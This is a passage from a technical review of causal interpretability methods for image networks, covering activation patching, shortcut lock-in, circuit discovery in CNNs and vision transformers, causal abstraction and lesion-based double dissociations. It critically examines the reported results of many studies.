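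The same distinction between representing something and relying on it matters for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training pictures but are irrelevant to the task. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) search automatically for the visual concepts that encode a shortcut in a trained model and use causal tests to check whether the model relies on them.

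### When a local swap stops working

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how deep into a network a shortcut's effect can still be undone at the place where it entered. Their two main datasets were Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. UrbanCars has two shortcuts for telling urban cars from country cars, the background and a second object in the scene, and each agrees with the correct class 95% of the time.

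For each picture x, they made a matched picture x′ without the cue, either by pasting the same foreground onto the opposite kind of background or by removing the second object. Let M_l be a mask that is 1 at the positions the cue covers and 0 elsewhere. The swap at layer l is

h̃_l = (1 − M_l) · h_l(x) + M_l · h_l(x′)

In a Waterbirds picture, Wang and Lu kept the original activations at the positions over the bird and replaced those at the background positions with activations from the matched picture. They then ran the later layers to get new logits z̃_l. They made each swap separately, at 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in a ViT-B/16.

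They calculated two scores at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two ordinary runs that lies within the cue's original position:

L_l = Σ_{u in mask} ‖h_l(x)_u − h_l(x′)_u‖ / Σ_{all u} ‖h_l(x)_u − h_l(x′)_u‖

where u is a position in the feature maps or a token. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the swap removes:

W_l = (z_c(x) − z̃_{l,c}) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x′))

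where c is the class the network predicts for the original picture. If the waterbird logit is 5 over water, 2 over land and 2.6 after the swap, then W is 2.4/3, or 0.8. *Where To Look?* (2026) uses the matching ratio for the opposite operation. It restores one token at a time in the image encoder of a vision-language model and measures how much of the similarity between picture and text comes back.

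Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in once W has fallen to 0.2 or below for three tested layers in a row, and locality as having declined once it has fallen to half its starting value for two layers in a row. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5, about half of the usable pairs.

| Pictures and network | Locality declined before lock-in | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Gain from correcting before lock-in |
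|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 7.0 points |

Depth runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last. The gain compares worst-group accuracy under the best correction before lock-in with worst-group accuracy under the best one after it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut that the network classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds over land.

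On these figures, most pairs go through a stretch of layers where the cue's effect has spread beyond its original position, but swapping the activations at that position still removes much of the effect. Lock-in depth varies considerably from picture to picture. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the middle half of the pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. Results were similar on two other datasets, with median depths of 0.60 to 0.67.

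### How much of this is built in?

Convolution, pooling and attention all spread a cue's effect, so some loss of locality is inevitable. For a small cue, such as the second object in UrbanCars, this spreading alone would make locality fall sharply.

Spreading alone would not halve locality when the background is large. If the background covers 80% of the positions and the difference spreads evenly, locality is 0.8. For it to fall to 0.5, the positions over the bird would have to differ four times as much, on average, as the background positions, even though the bird's pixels are identical in both pictures. This could happen if later layers concentrate the evidence for a class on the main object, but that would be a more specific process than spreading. The Waterbirds figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each picture the masks covered.

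The loss of withdrawability is also partly a result of the method, at least for the transformer. Wang and Lu never include the CLS token in the mask, so in a standard ViT W must be exactly 0 after the last block. A pair then counts as locked in if the swap also fails at the two blocks before. The depth at which pairs lock in is therefore more informative than how often they do.

One of the paper's breakdowns doesn't fit the transformer architecture. Averaged over the four settings, 6.8% of pairs stayed withdrawable at every layer and 3.3% fluctuated without a lasting drop. No transformer pair should be in the first group. About 8.8% of transformer pairs had no lock-in, but the second group could include at most 6.6% of all transformer pairs, so some are unaccounted for.

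The ResNet result is better evidence because the architecture doesn't guarantee it. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions before a single fully connected layer, so a swap at the background positions can change the logits even at the end of the network. If W is below 0.2 at that point, more than 80% of the cue's effect on the logit comes from positions outside the cue.

The appendix reports several controls:

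- Replacing a background with another of the same kind, such as one lake with another, did not produce the same pattern. Neither did swapping random regions of the same size. Swapping regions next to the cue had an intermediate effect.
- Enlarging the mask by up to four rings of positions delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it. For ResNet-50, lock-in also remained common when the mask grew along with the units' receptive fields.
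- Using a different replacement background gave similar depths for the same picture, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs. The median difference was 0.11 of the network's depth, so the figure for any single picture is rough.

These controls make it unlikely that the ResNet's lock-in results only from drawing the mask too tightly. They are less helpful for the transformer, because even the enlarged masks excluded the CLS token.

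Even when a local swap fails, the cue's influence is reversible, because copying the whole layer from the matched run would remove it at any depth. Wang and Lu accept this and define lock-in only as a loss of control from the cue's original position.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched activations in vision-language models between pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Patching only the last token, as is common in language models, did not work because the visual information was spread over many image tokens. Patching all the image tokens preserved 97–101% of the effect of patching the full sequence in several models, and 70% in Qwen2-VL.

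A failed swap also does not show that the evidence has left its original position, because the network may have copied it elsewhere. In the earlier example where the dog logit is 2·max(A, B), corrupting A has no effect while B is intact, even though A alone would be enough. Wang and Lu swapped in only one direction, from the picture without the cue to the picture with it. Swapping in the other direction would help distinguish a cue that has moved from one that has been copied.

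More generally, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching effect includes interactions between components as well as the effect through the patched component. W therefore reflects such interactions too, not only what the cue's original position contributes.

### Correcting a cue at the right depth

Wang and Lu used their measurements to build a correction method, Evidence Reset. One small network looks at the picture and the cue's mask and chooses a layer, or chooses to leave the run alone. Another fills in the masked positions at that layer with an estimate of what their activity would be without the cue, based on the activity around them. The classifier itself stays fixed. During training, the target is the layer before lock-in with the highest value of

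(1 − L_l) · W_l

with both scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. This favours layers where the cue has begun to spread but a local swap still works. Once trained, the method needs a mask but no matched picture.

Averaged over the two architectures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.8% without correction, 91.4% with correction at the best fixed layer, and 93.8% with a layer chosen for each picture. On UrbanCars the figures were 47.7%, 73.9% and 77.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting at the best fixed layer. Choosing a layer for each picture adds another 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

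The gains of 6.1 to 8.6 points from correcting before lock-in come from a different comparison. For each picture, Wang and Lu picked the best layer on each side of lock-in using the true label and the prediction for the matched picture, neither of which a deployed system would have.

The comparison also favours layers before lock-in. Roughly 60% of the tested layers come before a typical lock-in, so a random choice would land there about 60% of the time. The best layer came before lock-in in 83–91% of cases, but training could account for part of the difference. The correction was trained only at layers before each picture's own lock-in, so it had less training at deep layers. Some of its poor performance there may reflect this and not a loss of local control.

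Some other figures are hard to reconcile. Wang and Lu score each correction by how far the prediction remains from the one for the matched picture, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no improvement. Removing the cue from the picture itself should score 0 if the edited picture is the matched one, but they report 0.36 and 0.41. This weakens the claim that correcting a cue inside the network works better than removing it from the input. They also report 85.4% with a perfect mask in their test of inaccurate masks on Waterbirds, well below the 93.8% in their main results.

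The experiments with two shortcuts suggest that different cues need correction at different depths. On UrbanCars, correcting the background and the second object together at one layer gave 78.3% worst-group accuracy. Correcting the background first, and then the second object at the same layer or a later one, gave 80.1%. Correcting only the background made the network depend slightly more on the second object.

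### Mapping the evidence in a picture

Patching can also show which parts of an image support a model's answer. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a vision transformer first processes a blank white image. The researchers then replace the activations of one patch and its eight neighbours with those from a real image, at every layer up to two-thirds of the network's depth. They assign the resulting class score to the central patch, and repeat the procedure for every patch to produce a map of the evidence.

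The inserted tokens come from a run on the full picture, so they include context that attention has gathered from other patches. Pasting the same small square of pixels onto a blank picture would lose this context. However, the context also makes the map harder to interpret, because a patch can score highly due to evidence that entered the network at another patch. In the counting network, for example, the token at A came to carry information about B.

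This is why Izadi and colleagues stop at two-thirds of the depth. In a 24-layer CLIP model, object patches attend mainly to other patches of the same object until around the middle layers, and then increasingly to the background. Maps made with a cutoff in the middle layers were the most accurate, although the exact choice made little difference. The cutoff is close to the depth at which local swaps stop working in Wang and Lu's transformers, and to the layers where object patches stop affecting the count. These depths agree only loosely, because the three studies use different networks and criteria.

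Izadi and colleagues compared their maps with those from ten other methods. To test whether the highest-ranked regions mattered to the network, they removed regions from the picture or revealed them in a blurred copy, in order of rank, and tracked the network's score for the class. With a good ranking, the score falls quickly as regions are removed and rises quickly as they are revealed. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two score curves, and how often the highest point on the map was on the object.

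| Network | Area difference, patching | Area difference, best rival | Highest point on object, patching | Highest point on object, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| CLIP-L | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8% | 70.3% |

Patching usually gave better maps than the other methods, though not for every network and measure. On especially difficult ImageNet pictures, two other methods had a larger area difference than patching.

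The method tests only whether a small region is sufficient, so it can miss evidence that works only together with a distant region. Inserting a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst maps, which suggests that such combinations matter at least over short distances. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that a patch of real activity surrounded by blank tokens is an unnatural state. Changing the blank picture's colour or filling it with noise made little difference to the results of the removal and blurring tests.

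### Swapping feature maps between clean and adversarial pictures

A swap can select feature maps instead of positions. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) copied maps at the first convolutional layer from a run on an adversarial image into a run on the original. They used only images that the network normally classified correctly.

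In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this layer has 16 maps. Copying a single map lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. Coppola and Lee then tried all 560 possible sets of three. Most had little effect, but the worst lowered accuracy by 98 points with the other 13 maps unchanged. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, copying certain sets of four maps out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

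An accuracy of 2% is far below the 10% that guessing would give on ten classes. The three maps must therefore have both deprived the later layers of useful information and supplied evidence for wrong answers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Zero ablation of the same maps would not test for spoofing, because it would remove the adversarial signal along with the normal one.

Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment with two other kinds of attack. These lowered accuracy as much as the first only when nearly all the maps came from the adversarial run. But the sets of maps that changed the logits most were largely the same for all three attacks, so the weakness seems to come more from the network's filters than from any one attack.

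Maps whose filters had larger weights tended to be more vulnerable. This may simply be because larger weights amplify the pixel changes, so copying these maps changes the layer more. Coppola and Lee did not adjust for the size of this change, so it is unclear whether later layers are also especially sensitive to these maps. They also swapped maps only at the first layer, so they did not test whether the attack's effect stays in a few maps or spreads to many as it passes through the network.

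## Tracing the routes between layers

Silencing or swapping a component shows how much it affects the output, but not how the effect reaches the output. A unit that responds to stripes could raise the zebra logit directly, or only by activating a later unit. Causal mediation analysis measures the effect through each route separately. Path patching extends the idea to networks with many possible routes, and circuit-discovery methods search for the few that matter.

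### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a stripes unit A feeds a later unit M, and both affect the zebra logit z. M is the mediator, because it passes on part of A's effect. A is 2 on a zebra photograph and 0 on a matched picture without the zebra. M computes ReLU(2A − 1), so it is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If primes mark values from the corrupted run, the three effects are:

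total = z(A, M) − z(A′, M′)

direct = z(A, M′) − z(A′, M′)

indirect = z(A′, M) − z(A′, M′)

Total and direct effects are defined as in the Hydra experiments, except that here the direct effect is measured with M held at its corrupted value. The indirect effect is measured with M set to its clean value while the logit still receives the corrupted A. The table lists all three effects under different rules for the logit.

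| Zebra logit | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + 2M | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| max(A, M) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| min(A, M) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only when the two routes contribute independently. Their sum is too large under the max rule and too small under the min rule.

The two parts always add up to the total effect if the second step starts where the first one ended. Under the max rule, restoring A raises the logit from 0 to 2, and then restoring M raises it to 3. But restoring M first raises the logit from 0 to 3, and then restoring A adds nothing. The share of an effect attributed to a route can therefore depend on the order of restoration.

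### Path patching

Path patching isolates what one component sends to another. It works because a component's input is a sum of terms from earlier components or feature maps. To test the connection, or edge, from A to B, a researcher runs the network on the clean picture and replaces only A's term in B's input with its value from the corrupted run. Everything else still receives A's clean output. B's new output then passes through the later layers.

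Suppose A is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the rest of the network computes

B = ReLU(A − 1)

C = ReLU(A + B − 4)

z = A + B + 4C

| Edge patched | B | C | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 9 | |
| A to logit | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A to C | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B to logit | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B to C | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Silencing B would lower the logit by 6, of which 2 comes through B's direct edge to the logit and 4 through C (see the table). The drops for the three edges that leave A add up to 13, but corrupting A completely lowers the logit by only 9. The sum is larger because C requires both A and B, so its contribution disappears whether the patch blocks A's direct edge to C or the route through B.

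Patching the edge from A to B affects every route that begins with that edge. To isolate the path from A through B and C, a researcher would also keep B's direct contribution to the logit at its clean value, and the logit would then fall by 4.

The number of edges is the main practical difficulty. Two neighbouring 512-map layers of VGG-16 have 262,144 edges between them, not counting longer paths.

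### Circuits traced by hand

Researchers found the first detailed circuits in image classifiers by reading the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the "Circuits" series in the online journal *Distill*, describes how a network combines curve detectors into circle detectors, wheel and window detectors into car detectors, and detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue into dog-head detectors.

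An explanation of a circuit can be persuasive without being right, so Olah and colleagues propose testing it by using it to predict what editing the circuit's weights will change. They argue that claims about circuits are much easier to falsify than claims about a whole network, though each circuit is only a tiny part of the network.

Curve detectors became the main test case. According to *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, they go only modestly beyond the edge detectors that researchers already accept, and artificial curves are easy to generate. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) builds its curve detectors, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The hand-set neurons responded much like the trained ones to synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations.

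This is good evidence that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect simple curves. But the hand-built version worked less well with colours and textures, so the real neurons do something more.

Tracing single neurons can miss parts of a circuit. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that were not apparent in any individual neuron. These detectors filled gaps in the known set.

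### Early automatic methods

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) fitted a causal graph to a classifier's activity. They first trained autoencoders to compress the activity at several layers into a small number of feature images while preserving the network's classification. They added penalties to encourage smooth, sparse features that people might recognise.

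They then randomly set each feature image to zero with probability 0.1 and recorded the effect on later features and the output. They averaged each feature over all positions and sorted the averages into two bins, roughly "low" and "high". From these data they estimated how the probability of each feature's value depended on the features in the previous layer.

In a VGG-16 that detected pedestrians, a feature that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an average causal effect of 0.097 on the output. One that responded to feet had an effect of only 0.0007, so whether feet were visible apparently mattered little.

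Harradon and colleagues assumed the structure of their graph and estimated the strength of its connections. They let every feature affect every feature in the next layer but let none skip a layer, which would be a poor assumption for a ResNet, where some connections do skip layers. They also reduced each feature image to "low" or "high", which discards where the feature appears, so their method would miss an effect that depends on the position of a foot.

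In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) multiplied a unit's outgoing weights by a factor β, either zero or a fraction. For the units that receive those connections, this is equivalent to scaling the sending unit's activity. They measured the resulting change in a class's logit over many images and tested whether the average change differed from zero at the 5% level.

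The search starts at the class logit and moves back layer by layer towards the input. Units in the last hidden layer whose removal significantly lowers the logit become the targets for the layer before. At each step, the method changes all of a unit's connections to the chosen targets at once, so it does not test them individually.

Between 98% and 100% of the selected units appeared in every run, whichever value of β the researchers used. In four ImageNet classifiers, removing fewer than 20% of a class's top-ranked units sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Removing units that the test had marked as harmful to a class could raise accuracy on that class.

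Statistical significance is a weak criterion for belonging to a circuit. Suppose removing a unit lowers the logit by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This effect is not significant with 100 pictures (z = 0.2) but is significant with 10,000 (z = 2). With enough pictures, almost every unit would have a significant effect, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

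### Edges in a vision transformer

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in two vision transformers, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model. In their method, Vi-CD, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects a node to any later node that reads its output from the running total.

All the heads in a layer share one receiving node to reduce the number of edges, though each head still sends its output separately. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 edges instead of about 11,600. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, explains that one head can influence another by changing its queries (what it searches for), its keys (what it finds a match with) or its values (what it copies). Because the receiving node is shared, an edge in a Vi-CD circuit does not show which of these changed.

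For the corrupted run, Żukowska and colleagues used pictures in which software had cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. The search then goes through the edges in turn:

1. Start with every edge carrying its clean activity.
2. Replace one edge's contribution with its value from the corrupted run, and measure the change in the target class's logit.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge corrupted. Otherwise, restore it.
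4. Move on to the next edge, keeping all earlier removals in place.

They used 128 correctly classified photographs per class and set the threshold so that the circuit kept at least 80% of the original performance. On ViT-B, circuits with roughly 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, classified the target class almost perfectly. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and a simpler one did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD is slower because it has to patch every edge at least once. The paper lists thresholds for 20 classes, so the result probably covers only those, not all 1,000.

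The other 90% of the network's edges still carry activity from the corrupted picture, including everything about the background, so this result doesn't show that the network could do without them. The circuit is enough to supply the information that the object adds. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it keeps background shortcuts out of the circuit, but it also means that Vi-CD cannot show whether the network relies on such a shortcut.

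Circuits for similar classes overlapped more. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shared more edges with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit overlapped most with those for other guns. When the researchers combined the circuits for two classes in CLIP, the combined circuit could tell those classes apart without further training.

### Blocking an attack along its route

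A circuit is more convincing if changing it has the predicted effect. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture makes CLIP label the picture with that word instead of the object. To search for the attack's circuit, they used pictures with text as the clean runs and the same pictures without text as the corrupted runs.

For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference v between its output with and without the text. During later runs, they removed this direction from the output h at each patch:

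c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

h′ = h − α · max(c, 0) · v

Here α sets the strength of the change. If h does not point towards v, c is zero or negative and the output stays the same. The table gives averages over 13 words that worked well as attacks.

| Text on the picture | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
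| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength that cut attack success by 90%, so the size of that fall partly reflects their choice. The small drop in accuracy, at least for the first two kinds of text, is more informative. Changing only the edges into early layers also worked, so the text's influence seems to enter identifiable routes early on.

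Changing random edges reduced attack success much less than changing the same number of edges in the circuit, and changing edges outside the circuit sometimes increased it. This is good evidence that the search found places where the attack's signal is concentrated.

The evidence was weaker in a test of matching pictures to captions, where an attacker had inserted words for weapons into the captions. Changing weapon circuits lowered the rate of wrong matches from 11.7% to about 5.2%, but changing random edges also lowered it, to about 9.0%. Around 40% of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the right circuit.

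### Circuits made of features

A list of heads and MLP blocks shows where information travels but not what it is about. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead builds circuits from sparse-autoencoder features, which people can label. It estimates the effect that an earlier feature u has on a logit m through a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

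where u′ is the feature's median value. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 3 to the logit, the estimated effect is 3. This is a gradient approximation, so it can miss later features that would switch on after a larger change.

The search selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the preceding layer that most affect them, and so on back to the input. In the circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate up to layer 5, features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector from colour contrasts and lines, much like the hand-traced circuits in InceptionV1.

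In the supervised ViT, these circuits recovered an average of 94.1% of the class logit over a range of sizes, compared with 61.4% for circuits of single neurons and 30.2% for random features. To test the routes themselves, the study removed a circuit's features at one layer and measured the activity of its later features. Activity fell by 54.5%, but it also fell by 35.6% in random circuits, so much of the drop may be due to general damage.

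One circuit showed that the network used graffiti as a shortcut for recognizing freight cars, which often have graffiti on them in ImageNet. The feature for freight cars depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers looked for shortcut features in seven classes and removed them. The network became better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contained only the misleading cue (the average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 points.

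The model averages each feature over all patches and bypasses the attention modules. This makes its circuits small enough to read, but they cannot show how information moves from one part of an image to another.

### Different circuits for the same class

Circuit discovery can find different circuits for the same class. Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. The overlap was only 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges would share about 150 edges at an overlap of 0.6 and about 178 at 0.8.

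They attribute this to redundancy, which could produce it through the pruning loop. If the dog logit is 2·max(A, B) and both units are equally active, the search can remove whichever edge it tests first but must then keep the other. Small differences between samples could change such choices, and each choice affects later ones.

Sampling noise is probably also part of the explanation, because the overlap rose steadily as the number of photographs increased from 8 to 128. Edges from attention heads were especially unstable. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by removing the edges unique to each circuit from the full network, first separately and then together, as in the tests on pairs of units.

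*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits in language models each preserved the model's behaviour, contained most of what produced it, and had no unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the sample. They delete each picture with a probability of 0.6, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if its estimated inclusion rate is reliably above 95%. The guarantee covers up to r changes to the set of pictures, where each change adds, deletes or replaces one picture:

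r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With an inclusion threshold τ of 0.95 and a deletion probability p of 0.6, r is 1. This is because replacing one picture can change the inclusion rate by at most 0.4, since 60% of the subsamples omit that picture. A rate above 0.95 therefore stays above 0.55, and most subsamples still include the component. This conclusion is somewhat weaker than the paper's theorem, under which the component would pass the 95% threshold again.

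Stability also does not imply uniqueness. If A and B are perfect backups for each other but the discovery method always selects A, the procedure will certify A and exclude B.

In image classifiers, Anani and colleagues built circuits from feature maps rather than edges and set all other maps to zero. The table gives accuracy on the circuit's own class in a ResNet-101, with each kind of circuit at its best size. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are especially hard for classifiers.

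| Pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits were also smaller, containing 34% of the maps compared with 70%. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes misleading features, such as hands and wrists in the circuit for digital watches.

A fragment of the network scored 94% where the whole network scored 7%, which is surprising. The test used only images of the circuit's own class, so a fragment that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the maps that support other classes could easily create such a bias. The false-alarm rate on other classes would show how much of the gain is real.

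### Testing a stated algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement and matches its variables to parts of the network. The researcher then checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

For example, the transformer that counts shapes might count squares and rectangles separately and then add the two numbers. Suppose one picture has two squares and one rectangle, and another has one square and three rectangles. Replacing the algorithm's rectangle count for the first picture with its count for the second changes its answer from 3 to 5. If the network implements this algorithm, copying the matching activity from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to 5. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the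 algorithm give the same answer.

Testing a network against an algorithm is more demanding than ordinary patching, because the algorithm predicts the exact answer after every swap. But it requires an alignment map, a rule for translating the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. The simplest maps assign each variable to a group of neurons. Linear maps let a variable correspond to directions that span many neurons, and nonlinear maps allow almost any reversible transformation.

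Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. Their other main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, every answer remains reachable from every layer, and the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

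Roughly, if each internal state identifies the input that produced it, a sufficiently complex map can work out the algorithm's variables from that input by itself. After a swap, it can convert the result into a state that makes the later layers give the predicted answer, so the map performs the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network.

Experiments confirmed that such maps can be learned. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares the items within each pair separately matched the early layers much better than the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it matched every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent evidence about depth disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network,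 where guessing would give 50%.

On a task that involves working out who receives an object, nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to untrained language models with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task.

The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and in the largest language model their accuracy followed the model's own progress in training more closely. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Using a linear map makes sense only if there is some reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

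Testing the maps on new inputs is a partial safeguard. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the nonlinear maps no longer produced the predicted answers. For an image classifier, a researcher could learn the map on some objects and test it on others. The researcher could also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy matched the algorithm equally well, the trained network's match would not be evidence that it implements the algorithm.

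## Lesions that separate one visual task from another

Lesions can test whether two tasks depend on the same parts of a network, even when nobody knows how the network performs either task. Neuropsychologists have long used this approach on the brain, looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first task but not the second and another lesion does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding speech. Neuropsychologists usually infer from this pattern that the two areas work somewhat independently.

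### What a double dissociation can prove

A single lesion isn't enough to show that two tasks rely on different units, because one task may simply be harder. Suppose a network needs any 80% of its units to recognise faces but only 50% to recognise objects. Removing 30% of the units would ruin face recognition and spare object recognition, even though both tasks use the same units. No lesion of this network could ruin object recognition and spare face recognition, so finding such a lesion would rule out this explanation.

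Two lesions can each impair a different task even when both tasks use the same units. Suppose units A and B are both 1, and the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 3A + B on faces and A + 3B on objects. Because of noise, the network answers reliably only when this lead is at least 2. Setting A to 0 cuts the lead to 1 on faces but leaves it at 3 on objects, so only face recognition becomes unreliable. Setting B to 0 instead makes only object recognition unreliable.

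| Unit removed | Lead on faces | Lead on objects | Reliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | Faces and objects |
| A | 1 | 3 | Objects only |
| B | 3 | 1 | Faces only |

Both tasks use both units, although accuracy would show a clean double dissociation here. The overlap appears in the leads, because removing A also lowers the lead for objects by one point. The dissociation still establishes that the tasks rely on A and B to different degrees.

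The best-known demonstration in a trained network is Plaut's (1995) *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the network learned to map written words to their meanings, and concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones. When processing concrete words, the network could therefore make better use of its recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Lesions to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and lesions to the recurrent connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words. Neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word, and random damage to either set could produce either deficit.

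Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and mechanism, in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. For example, if random lesions hurt two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 10 points, about 2% of lesions will hurt task 1 by at least 20 points more than task 2, and another 2% will do the opposite. Someone who saw only those lesions would infer that the two tasks depend on separate systems.

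*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* gives another reason for caution. It applies neuroscience methods to a simulation of the Atari games console's processor, which has 3,510 transistors, as the processor runs three video games. If removing one transistor stopped only one game, that transistor would not necessarily be specific to the game. It might carry out a general step, such as part of an addition, that the other two games happen not to need.

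Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers should weigh each case alongside other evidence. This is easier with artificial networks than with patients, because researchers can compare a chosen lesion with random lesions of the same size.

### One network for faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single VGG-16 to recognise 1,714 people and 423 object categories, without reserving any filters for either task. They then looked in each layer for the filters whose removal most impaired performance on each task.

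The two tasks separated most clearly in the last convolutional layer. There the researchers labelled the top 20% of filters for each task, about 102 of 512, as face-specific or object-specific. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, give the accuracy of this network before and after removing each set:

| Task | Intact network | Without the task's own filters | Loss |
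|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 92.5% | 30.5% | 62.1 points |
| Objects | 52.3% | 21.2% | 31.2 points |

The paper gives the face loss as 59.8 points, which doesn't match the accuracies it reports. Accuracy on faces fell by twice as many points, but it started much higher. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses are 67% and 60%.

Removing a filter set is expected to cause large losses on its own task, partly because the researchers chose the filters by how much their removal hurts that task. The evidence for separation is that the two sets differ and each matters mainly to its own task. A split in the later layers also makes sense if both tasks can use the same edges and textures but need different features after that. Consistent with this, Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects were poor at telling people apart.

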